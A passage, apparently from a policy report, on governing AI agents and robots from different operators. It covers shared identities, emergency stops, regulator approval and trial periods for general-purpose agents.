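The Nashville speed signs have one operator and one shared policy, so their safety does not depend on agent identities or joint tests between companies. Reliable sensors matter much more. A warehouse that buys robots from two suppliers needs joint tests and compatible records, and it can require both in its contracts. A delivery robot on a public road will meet machines whose owners have made no such agreements, so its operator should have to show that the robot is safe even without shared identities or a common emergency stop.

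If an operator cannot show this, a regulator can refuse permission or restrict where and how the agents run. A single operator cannot provide some of the missing pieces, such as a trusted issuer of identities. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to set one up.

The agendas also describe a problem for the people who approve new systems. Conventional risk assessment requires a list of everything a system may do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. The usual solution is to restrict the agent to a narrow task. Two alternatives are to approve each of its plans and to let it build up a record during a trial period, as an apprentice does. An agent that keeps learning would need a new trial period after each significant update.
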